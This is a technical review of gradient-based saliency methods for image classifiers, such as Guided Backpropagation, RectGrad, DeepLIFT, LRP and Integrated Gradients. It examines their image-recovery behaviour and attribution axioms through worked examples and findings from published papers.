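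Adding layers made little difference. The proposed explanation is that in a deep random network, the signal reaching the first layer still behaves like random draws with mean zero, so the reasoning for one hidden layer carries over. In an untrained VGG-16, both rectified methods reproduced the fine detail of the photograph. The results on ResNet-50 were similar apart from a grid-like texture, tentatively attributed to the skip connections.

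### What training changes

Trained weights are far from random, so the theorem no longer applies directly. Nie and colleagues offer a looser argument for this case. Many trained filters in the first layer detect edges, so patches without edges activate few of them and drop out of the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches. The resulting map is a partial copy of the image, similar to the output of a simple edge detector but with less background.

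The missing parts could still be informative about the chosen class if different patches were missing for each class. Nie and colleagues argue that this is not the case. They compared the histograms of incoming weights for two randomly chosen units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found them very similar. From this they infer that all the units in the layer have nearly the same map, so changing the class can only rescale it. This inference is weak because weight vectors with identical histograms can point in opposite directions, as (1, −1) and (−1, 1) do.

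Their experiments support the conclusion better. They loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. The Guided Backpropagation map lost more of the background as they loaded more convolutional layers. Loading the final, fully connected layers, which turn the features into class scores, changed almost nothing. They also randomised one layer of the trained network at a time. Randomising the first layer blurred the map, randomising a middle layer left much of the background, and randomising a late convolutional layer still gave a clean map without background.

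These results support a weaker conclusion than Nie and colleagues' claim that the rectified maps are unrelated to the network's decisions. The trained filters affect the map, and a patch that activates nothing cannot support any class. But a patch that appears in the map may have supported a class other than the one the user asked about.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, interpret the resemblance more favourably, as a picture of the information the network uses. To find where information disappears, they replaced the backward signal at a chosen layer with that layer's activations and continued the backward pass from there. Colour was already missing when they started from low layers, whereas only the higher layers removed background such as branches. The experiment helps locate the filtering, but it does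 not by itself explain why one class scored highest, because information that reaches a high layer is available to every class.

### Products of non-negative matrices

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) gives another reason why the later layers can have so little effect. Its proof concerns methods that pass back a relevance score instead of a derivative. Under the z⁺ rule, each unit divides its score among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation, and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) with α = 1 and β = 0 use this rule. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries.

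A product of many such matrices tends towards rank one, which means that all its columns point in the same direction. Suppose every layer has the same matrix, with rows (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8), and two classes send back entirely different signals, (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| Layers passed | Signal that began as (1, 0) | Signal that began as (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.200, 0.800) |
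| 2 | (0.440, 0.560) | (0.280, 0.720) |
| 4 | (0.350, 0.650) | (0.325, 0.675) |
| 8 | (0.334, 0.666) | (0.333, 0.667) |

After eight layers, the two signals are almost identical. Each new signal is a mixture of the matrix's columns with non-negative weights, so it lies between them, and the range of possible directions narrows with every layer. Later layers can change the signal's size, but programs usually rescale a map before displaying it. Negative entries can prevent the narrowing. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) turns every signal by 45 degrees, so signals that start at right angles stay at right angles.

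The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Sixt and colleagues say that fully connected layers meet these conditions. In convolutional layers the narrowing is slower, and with 1 × 1 filters it happens separately at each location. Real networks have a limited number of layers, but in a simulation with random non-negative matrices the size of VGG-16's layers, the product's columns became identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications.

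The proof does not cover DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation or RectGrad, because their backward passes use the ordinary weights, which can be negative, and their additional blocking makes the calculation non-linear. Sixt and colleagues regard this as a different failure and rely on Nie and colleagues for the theory. To test rectified methods themselves, they sent two random signals back through the network from a late layer and measured the cosine similarity between the results, where 1 means the same direction. They did this for 200 images on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for all the altered methods except DeepLIFT and a version of LRP that is equivalent to Gradient × Input.

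DeepLIFT keeps separate positive and negative scores but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this influence, DeepLIFT's signals converged too, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that negative values preserve information from later layers. It doesn't explain why the direction the signals converge to looks like a photograph, but that direction depends on the layers closest to the pixels, where much of the fine detail is still present.

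Zheng and colleagues doubt the rank-one explanation. When they set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. This shouldn't happen if changes to the upper layers can never affect the maps. But the narrowing in convolutional layers is slow and partly local, so a large deletion higher up could still cut off the signal to whole regions of the image.

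### Does RectGrad avoid image recovery?

Kim and colleagues accept Nie and colleagues' result for DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation but deny that it applies to RectGrad, because RectGrad's criterion, activation times gradient, does not follow a normal distribution and its threshold τ varies from layer to layer. They are right that the original proof does not cover RectGrad, but RectGrad could still behave as the theorem describes.

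In a random network with one hidden layer, RectGrad recovers the image if there are enough filters. Whether it keeps a filter depends on the output weight and on how strongly the filter responds to the patch, which is determined by the filter's component along the patch. The perpendicular component has no effect. Random filters are equally likely to point to either side of the patch, so their perpendicular components cancel and only the patch's direction remains. The filters don't have to be normally distributed, and a higher τ only reduces the number that are kept. In the eight-filter example with τ = 1.5, RectGrad keeps only (1, 0) for class A and (0.7, 0.7) for class B, both within 27 degrees of the patch.

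Zheng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and the z⁺ rule, assuming one hidden layer and weights that are equally likely to point in any direction. Their theorem for deeper networks is more limited and assumes that the filters have equal length and are at right angles to each other. A VGG-16 with random weights comes close to meeting these conditions, but the trained network fits them less well.

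They also measured the resemblance on ImageNet photographs, with RectGrad's threshold at the 90th percentile. Starting at the top of VGG-16, they replaced the ordinary backward rule with a rectified one, layer by layer, and calculated the cosine similarity between the map and the photograph. The similarity rose as more layers used the RectGrad rule, as it did for Guided Backpropagation, and was much higher in the random network than in the trained one. Random weights from a non-normal distribution that treated all directions equally gave about as high a similarity as normal ones, while weights from a distribution that favoured some directions gave a significantly lower one. These results are strong evidence against the idea that RectGrad escapes the resemblance for lack of a normal distribution.

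The threshold could still matter in practice. Kim and colleagues suggest setting it above the 80th percentile to highlight important features instead of reconstructing the image. At their usual setting, the 98th percentile, a layer with 256 filters passes on about five per location on average, which gives a rough copy of the image at best. However, Sixt and colleagues also used the 98th percentile, and random signals from late layers still arrived in nearly the same direction.

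Kim and colleagues also offer experimental evidence, based on a test by Nie and colleagues. In the original test, a barely visible alteration made VGG-16 classify a panda as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed. When Kim and colleagues altered images in the same way, some RectGrad maps changed a lot and others barely at all. Where RectGrad's map stayed the same, the other methods' maps did too. Kim and colleagues suggest that the alteration may have switched very few ReLUs on or off in these cases. They conclude that RectGrad is at least as class sensitive as the other methods.

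The maps that changed show that RectGrad is not simply copying the photograph. But the attack alters the activations inside the network as well as the predicted class, and either could have changed the map. Smilkov and colleagues found that plain gradients can vary widely between nearly identical images even when the class stays the same. A cleaner test is to keep the image fixed and change only the class to be explained.

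### Multiplication by the pixel values

RectGrad's last step multiplies the map by the pixel values, which makes it look more like the image, as in Gradient × Input. This step cannot be the only cause of the resemblance, because Guided Backpropagation's maps also resemble the image without it. Zheng and colleagues also found that RectGrad's maps from random networks matched the image even before the multiplication.

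The multiplication can make a map miss what the classifier detects. For an experiment in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, the researchers inserted a black square into a random half of 4,000 photographs and trained a small network to tell the two halves apart. The network reached 99.8 per cent accuracy on test images. The photographs' content didn't help with this task, so the network must have relied on the squares. Yet RectGrad gave every pixel inside the squares a score of zero, because black had the value 0. Without the multiplication, the squares showed up in the map.

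The same happened with a network trained on photographs of faces. When the researchers used RectGrad to find which pixels indicated eyeglasses, it highlighted the area around a pair of dark sunglasses and left out the lenses.

ImageNet classifiers commonly use rescaled pixel values, which move this blind spot from black to mid-grey. On ResNet-50, this affected photographs of great grey owls, and the version without the multiplication represented the birds better. Integrated Gradients has a similar blind spot for pixels that match its baseline.

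*Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* also suggests that multiplying by the input is a simple reason why some modified maps hardly deteriorate when researchers randomise a network's weights. It may contribute, because the input image stays the same whatever the weights are. But Guided Backpropagation maps change little when the later layers' weights are randomised, even without this multiplication, so removing it from RectGrad would not make its maps depend on those layers.

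## What do sensitivity and implementation invariance require, and which methods meet them?

Experiments alone rarely settle whether a map is wrong. If a researcher deletes the image pixels that are brightest in the map and the class score barely falls, the method may have marked the wrong pixels, or the classifier may be responding oddly to an image with holes in it because it never saw one in training. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, report that they could not think of an empirical test that separated a bad method from a bad model or an unnatural image. They therefore proposed axioms, or properties that any attribution method should have, and checked existing methods against them on networks small enough to work through by hand.

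### Sensitivity

Sensitivity(a) requires a feature to get a nonzero attribution if an input and a baseline differ only in that feature and the network gives them different outputs, because nothing else can have caused the difference. Sensitivity(b) requires that a feature always gets zero attribution if the output doesn't depend on it at all. Economists who study how to share the cost of a project call this second axiom Dummy.

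The plain gradient breaks Sensitivity(a) in a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, x is responsible for the whole rise, but the gradient at 2 is zero because the output has saturated. Gradient × Input also gives zero here. It assigns zero to any input whose value is 0, which can violate sensitivity even where the gradient is large.

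SmoothGrad helps only a little. At x = 2, a noisy copy of the input reaches the sloping part of f only if its noise is below −1. With σ = 0.4, a fifth of the range from 0 to 2, about 0.6 per cent of copies do, so the average gradient over 50 copies is exactly zero about three-quarters of the time. Even with unlimited copies, SmoothGrad fails at the peak of 1 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which is at x = 1, because the slopes on the two sides cancel.

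Rectified methods also miss features whose gradient is not zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use this network:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

The output is 1 at (3, 1) and 2 at (3, 0), so x₂ must get a nonzero attribution when (3, 0) is the baseline.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient × Input | 3 | −1 |
| DeconvNet | 1 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 0 |
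| RectGrad, τ = 0 | 3 | 0 |

The signal that arrives at ReLU(x₂) is −1, and all three rectified methods block it. In their main text, Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure of DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation differently, saying that both pass a signal only through active ReLUs. That is true of Guided Backpropagation but not of DeconvNet, which ignores whether a ReLU is active. The argument in their appendix covers both methods because the signal at ReLU(x₂) is never positive, so x₂ gets zero attribution for every input.

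Rectified methods break Sensitivity(b) too, as a made-up network shows:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

The two ReLUs are separate units that always cancel, so the output is x₁. At (1, 2), the plain gradient is (1, 0). DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation block the negative signal and give (1, 1). RectGrad with τ = 0 gives (1, 2), which assigns x₂ twice as much attribution as x₁ even though x₂ has no effect on the output. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained network, but wherever similar units partly cancel, a rectified map can overstate the features they share.

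### Is a zero gradient a mistake?

In the flat example, the method in Srinivas and Fleuret's *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) credits the network's biases instead of x. The network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has one bias outside the ReLU and one inside it, both equal to 1. At x = 2, the method assigns 1 to the outer bias and 0 to the inner one, which accounts for the whole output without a baseline. Srinivas and Fleuret consider this an advantage, because the credit a baseline method gives to x depends on the baseline chosen. If the baseline were 3 instead of 0, the output would be the same at both points, and Sensitivity(a) would not require x to receive any credit.

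A saliency map of a ReLU network can either describe the linear piece that contains the image or account for the whole output. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a map with one number per input cannot, in general, do both. A linear piece with D inputs has D weights and a bias, so D numbers cannot describe it completely.

Similarly, a purely local method cannot satisfy both sensitivity axioms. Above x = 1, the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is identical to a network that outputs 1 for every input, so a method that depends only on the local piece gives x the same attribution in both. Sensitivity(b) requires that attribution to be zero in the constant network, while Sensitivity(a) requires it to be nonzero in the other. The plain gradient violates Sensitivity(a). This is a fault if the reader wants to know what each input contributed to the output, but not if they want to know how a small change to the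 image would affect it.

Sensitivity(a) is also a weak requirement. It covers only pairs of inputs that differ in one feature, so it doesn't directly constrain the attributions for a photograph and a black image, which differ in almost every pixel. Nor does it restrict the sign or size of an attribution. A method that gave x₂ a value of +100 in the two-input example would pass, although x₂ lowers the output. Completeness is stricter because it fixes the sum of the attributions, and it applies to any pair of inputs.

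### Implementation invariance

Implementation invariance requires a method to give identical attributions to any two functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs are equal for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues reason that attribution means dividing the credit or blame for an output among the inputs, and this definition doesn't depend on how the network computes the output. They add that the axiom matters in practice because networks often have more parameters than they need, so different weights can produce the same function, and the random starting point may affect which weights training arrives at. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that without the axiom, attributions may carry information about the architecture.

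Gradients meet this requirement because a derivative is a property of the function. It is therefore the same for two equivalent networks, although the backward pass calculates it through the internal steps. If g affects f by way of an intermediate quantity h, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂g = ∂f/∂h · ∂h/∂g

and h drops out of the result. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients only combine gradients at several points, so they are invariant too. Researchers still rely on this argument for new methods, as in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026).

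DeepLIFT replaces each derivative with an average slope, the change in a unit's output between the reference and the input divided by the change in what the unit receives. Sundararajan and colleagues state that the chain rule does not hold for such slopes in general. Their formula contains only one intermediate quantity, though, and in that case the changes in h cancel and the rule does hold. The problem arises when a unit combines several inputs, as in their pair of equivalent networks:

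f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

When x₁ is at least 1, the two formulas agree term by term, and when x₁ is below 1, both outputs are zero. With (0, 0) as the reference and (3, 1) as the input, the last ReLU in f has an input that rises from −1 to 1 and an output that rises from 0 to 1, a slope of ½. In g, the last ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, a slope of 1. DeepLIFT's basic rule, Rescale, therefore gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. The gradient at (3, 1) is (1, −1) for both.

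The same pair shows that DeepLIFT violates Sensitivity(b). A network that computes f − g always outputs zero, so it depends on neither input, but DeepLIFT gives the inputs attributions of (−0.5, 0.5).

Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives different attributions for f and g, but this depends on how the rule handles biases. If the rule redistributes the bias's share of the score to the inputs in proportion to their contributions, LRP gives (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1), like DeepLIFT. If it leaves that share with the bias, LRP gives (3, −1) for both networks, like Gradient × Input. They also say that LRP addresses the sensitivity problem. But in the flat example, the only unit connected to x is inactive at x = 2 and contributes nothing, so x gets no attribution under either version of the rule.

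*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) proposes rewriting a network in a standard form before applying rules such as LRP, for example by merging neighbouring linear layers. This removes differences that come from splitting one linear step into two. It wouldn't make f and g alike, because one subtracts 1 before a ReLU and the other subtracts it after.

Sundararajan and colleagues fault rectified methods only for breaking sensitivity, but these methods also break implementation invariance. The function x is equal to

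3 − ReLU(3 − x) + ReLU(x − 3)

for every x. At x = 2, the methods give x these attributions:

| Method | Network that outputs x directly | Network with the two ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 |
| DeconvNet | 1 | 1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 0 |
| RectGrad, τ = 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the network with the two ReLUs, when x < 3, ReLU(3 − x) is active but receives a signal of −1, while ReLU(x − 3) receives +1 but is inactive. Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad block both signals and give x a value of 0. At x = 4, ReLU(x − 3) is active and Guided Backpropagation gives 1, although the function has the same slope everywhere. DeconvNet gets the right answer when x < 3 because two errors cancel. It blocks the −1 signal, which should pass through the active ReLU, and passes the +1 signal, which the inactive ReLU should stop. The earlier network x₁ + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂) shows that DeconvNet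 lacks implementation invariance, since DeconvNet gives x₂ a value of 1 there and 0 in a network that outputs x₁ directly.

It is unclear how often such differences arise in trained networks. One common way to change a ReLU network's weights without changing its function is to double the weights and bias going into a unit and halve the weights coming out. This leaves all three rectified maps unchanged because the signal keeps its sign and, in RectGrad's product a·R, the activation doubles while the signal halves. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the maps either. The rectified methods fail when a different arrangement of positive and negative contributions produces the same function, which is a more substantial change to the network.

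The invariance of gradients also has a small exception. At exactly x = 3, both ReLUs receive zero, so the backward pass in the two-ReLU network gives 0 although the true derivative is 1. Such corner points are rare enough to ignore in most images.

### Should an explanation depend on the internal computation?

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) includes implementation invariance in its definition of an attribution method but acknowledges that methods without it are possible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different interpretations of two models that make the same predictions, which would rule out methods without implementation invariance.

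The assumption is doubtful because a program that looks up memorised answers and one that calculates them can agree on every input. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which deals with models that explain their answers in words, makes the related point that two reasoning processes can give the inputs similar relevance while using completely different operations. The paper nevertheless conjectures that similar relevance across a large set of non-trivial tasks indicates that one model faithfully represents the other.

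According to *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, rule-based methods depend on the network's structure by design, because they explain a prediction through messages passed between units. *AttnLRP* (2024), which adapts LRP to transformers, argues that the freedom to choose rules allows more faithful explanations than noisy gradients do. This argument defends the rules by their results, but it doesn't show that two equivalent networks should have different maps.

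A stronger case for looking inside a network comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for explanations in terms of the features or concepts that a network learned, and two networks with the same outputs could have learned different ones. But not every internal detail is explanatory under the paper's account. A complete record of the network's calculation for one image always exists, but it is typically a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

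It is also hard to say which computation a network performs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a result about networks that solve a task. If researchers may translate a network's internal states in any way, then under mild further conditions the network implements every algorithm for the task that it is large enough for. An explanation based on the internal computation therefore needs to restrict how those states are translated.

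*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) takes a middle position on implementation invariance. It measures the influence of individual internal units, so its explanations depend on the network's structure. But because dividing the network into a lower and an upper part is an arbitrary choice of description, the paper requires a unit's influence to stay the same under any division that leaves the unit itself unchanged.

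None of this helps rectified maps much. In the network with the two ReLUs, Guided Backpropagation's zero at x = 2 does reflect the fact that x raises the output by suppressing a unit with a negative weight. But the reader sees only a dark pixel, which looks the same as an irrelevant one. Understanding how the network works requires an account of its units, and Sundararajan and colleagues accept that their own method doesn't address the network's logic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That is reasonable for the choice between a local map and a list of contributions, but it is a weaker defence of a method that credits a feature with no influence, since readers of either kind of explanation don't want that.

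### The same probabilities from different logits

Implementation invariance leaves open which output has to be equal. For logits z₁, z₂, …, the softmax formula is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same amount t to every logit multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(t), so the probabilities don't change, even if t differs from image to image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this affects saliency maps. Adding any function g of the image to all the logits changes every logit's gradient by the gradient of g, but leaves the probabilities and the training loss the same.

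If the logits of two classes are x₁ and x₂, adding 10x₃ to both changes the gradient map for class 1 from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 10). x₃ is now the brightest feature, although changing it cannot affect either class's softmax probability. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a standard image classifier, by summing the activations at the upper left position of the last pooling layer, multiplying the sum by 10 and adding the result to every logit. They then applied Grad-CAM, which combines activations and gradients from the last convolutional layer into a coarse map. Maps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change.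 Lerma and Lucas show only a few images, but the result for probabilities follows algebraically for any image. Further training wouldn't remove the alteration, because the loss doesn't depend on it.

Strictly speaking, gradients still satisfy implementation invariance here, because the altered logits are different functions. But a user who wants to know why the classifier chose a class would regard the two networks as the same classifier. Integrated Gradients has the same problem when applied to a logit. Sundararajan and colleagues define the network's output as a number between 0 and 1, so it can be a probability but generally not a logit.

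The gradient map of a probability nearly vanishes when the classifier is confident. With two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits, and at p = 0.999 that factor is about 0.001. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the gradient of the loss shrinks in the same way, so stray noise can dominate it. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this small factor, and anything added to both logits cancels. The map then concerns only why the network prefers one class to the other.

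Neither paper shows that ordinary training adds a misleading function to the logits, only that the loss would not penalise it. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients are informative because a logit also reflects how typical an image is of its class. To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset, with an extra loss term that strengthened this property. The network's gradients became better at identifying unimportant pixels, while a term with the opposite effect made them worse. This supports their suggestion, though the strengthened network's accuracy was 72.2 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent for the ordinary one. They advise against explaining classifiers with logit gradients, because these describe the images the network expects and not directly how it tells classes apart.

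### The methods compared

In the table below, "no" means at least one counterexample exists, and "yes" means the axiom holds wherever the necessary gradients exist. The output is whichever quantity the user chose to explain, so the table does not cover the problem with logits. The RectGrad entries use τ = 0, and the DeepLIFT entries use the Rescale rule.

| Method | Sensitivity(a) | Sensitivity(b) | Implementation invariance |
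|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient × Input | No | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeconvNet | No | No | No |
| Guided Backpropagation | No | No | No |
| RectGrad | No | No | No |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | No | No |
| LRP, biases keep their share | No | Yes | Yes |
| LRP, inputs take over the biases' share | No | No | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |

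## How does Integrated Gradients work, and do its axioms single it out?

Integrated Gradients (IG) satisfies all three axioms because it uses only gradients but computes them at many images instead of one. These images lie on a straight line from the baseline, often a black image, to the photograph. Even if the score has levelled off at the photograph, IG includes gradients from the part of the line where the score was rising. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced IG, argued that it is the natural choice among the methods with these properties. Later papers found gaps in the argument and repaired it with additional axioms. One of these papers disputes that IG's properties help a user predict how a network will behave.

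### The average gradient along a line

For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point in brackets moves from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, α = 0.5 gives the photograph at half brightness. The integral is the average derivative along the line, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes from baseline to input.

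In the flat example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient on the line from 0 to 2 is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

In the two-input network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), the outer ReLU receives 2α − 1 on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so it is inactive until halfway. The gradient is (0, 0) on the first half and (1, −1) on the second, so its average is (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying by the distances of 3 and 1 gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5), which add up to the network's output of 1. The equivalent network g has the same gradients and therefore the same attributions, whereas DeepLIFT's attributions changed to (2, −1) for g.

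The attributions always add up in this way, apart from some technical exceptions. Let φ(α) be the output at the point α on the line. When α grows by a small amount dα, feature i changes by (xᵢ − xᵢ′)dα, and the output changes by the sum of these changes, each multiplied by its derivative:

dφ/dα = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives φ(1) − φ(0), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Integrating the right side gives the sum of the IG attributions. Therefore

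Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

which is completeness. If the baseline's score is close to zero, the attributions divide up the score itself, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that it is.

The first example in this reference was S = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₃) at (1, 0.5, 0.2). Gradient × Input added up to 2.8, although S is 0.8. With a baseline of zero, the first ReLU switches on two-thirds of the way along the line from the baseline to the input, and IG gives about (0.67, 0.33, −0.2), which adds up to 0.8.

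*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* corrects the claim by Sundararajan and colleagues that completeness implies Sensitivity(a). A method that always assigned the entire difference in output to x₁ would be complete, but it would violate Sensitivity(a) whenever only x₂ had changed. IG avoids this because the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is zero for every unchanged feature.

### How many steps does the calculation need?

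A program can't evaluate the gradient at every point on the line, so it takes m evenly spaced points and averages:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (1/m) · Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Each point requires a backward pass, so an IG map with 100 steps takes about 100 times as much computation as a plain gradient map. For the flat example, where the exact answer is 1, the sum gives:

| Steps | Attribution of x |
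|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 0.993 |

The sum is too low because one of the points lands on the corner at x = 1, where software usually sets the derivative to zero. Using each interval's midpoint instead of its right-hand end gives exactly 1 with four steps. This is partly luck, since with five steps one midpoint lands on the corner and the result is 0.8.

Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the difference in score and to take more steps if they don't. For a highly non-linear translation network, they used 100 to 1,000 steps.

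The check takes little compute, but it can miss errors that cancel. The function ReLU(1 − x₂) − ReLU(1 − x₁) is zero at both (0, 0) and (2, 2). Its exact attributions between these points are (1, −1), but approximating the integral with four steps gives (0.5, −0.5). Both pairs sum to zero, so the check passes even though each attribution is half its correct value. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the two maps would reveal the error.

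### What the first maps showed

Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, using the gradient of the highest-scoring class and a black baseline. They summed the attributions over the three colour channels and scaled the photograph's pixels by the result. They compared each map with one made by multiplying the photograph by its plain gradient. They judged that IG better reflected the image's distinctive features, and they said the plain gradient highlighted irrelevant features in a picture of a fireboat because it lacks sensitivity.

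Sundararajan and colleagues also used IG on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. In their example, the attributions were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions. The attributions were positive at the edges of the lesions and negative inside them, from which the researchers conclude that the network focuses on the boundary.

The signs need careful interpretation because they describe the effect of changing each pixel from black to its actual value. Negative attributions inside a dark lesion may mean that brightening the interior lowers the predicted grade, and so that its darkness is evidence for the disease.

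Both demonstrations are visual. They show that IG can produce maps that look sensible to a person, but not that the networks used the highlighted pixels.

A chemistry example in the same paper is firmer evidence that attributions can be useful. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, several atoms had identical attributions despite being bonded to different atoms. This led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design, which made all atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type contribute identically. But plain gradients should have been identical for those atoms too, so the discovery doesn't favour IG.

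### Path methods and cost sharing

A straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. For any path γ(t) between them, the attribution of feature i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ · γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i changes. Methods of this form are path methods. The derivation of completeness carries over to them, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the path. But the shares do depend on it. For the product x₁·x₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the straight line gives (0.5, 0.5). Raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives (0, 1), since x₁ has no effect while x₂ is zero.

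IG is equivalent to a cost-sharing method from economics that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Their method divides the cost of a shared project among its participants when the total depends on how much each of them demands. In IG, the features correspond to the demands and the network's output corresponds to the total cost.

Sundararajan and colleagues used this connection to argue that IG is special. Their argument requires another axiom, linearity. If a network computes a·f₁ + b·f₂, its attributions must be a times those for f₁ plus b times those for f₂. They cite a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman as proof that only path methods always satisfy linearity, completeness, Sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance.

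They then use symmetry to choose the straight line. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. Symmetric features with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline should get equal attributions. A path that raises x₁ before x₂ gives them unequal attributions for x₁·x₂, as in the example above. Sundararajan and colleagues construct a similar function for any path on which one feature runs ahead of another, and conclude that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

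They acknowledge a rival that averages over many paths, the Shapley–Shubik method. It switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. The two methods disagree about min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0):

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ switched first | 0 | 1 |
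| x₂ switched first | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley–Shubik (average of the two) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| IG | 1 | 0 |

On the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller value, so IG gives it all the credit. This makes sense if x₁ is a bottleneck, since increasing x₂ slightly would not change the output. But the output would also be zero without x₂, which is a reason to split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

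Their objections to Shapley–Shubik are mainly practical. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one, and the number of possible orders is 10,000 factorial. Even a single order requires 10,000 evaluations of the network. Many of the intermediate images would also be patchworks of photograph and baseline, unlike anything seen in training, which they suspect could distort the attributions.

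### Gaps in the argument

Sundararajan and colleagues' proof of completeness assumes that the network is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. For example, Cantor's staircase rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, which is true of common networks. They also require the function to be differentiable at almost every point on the path itself.

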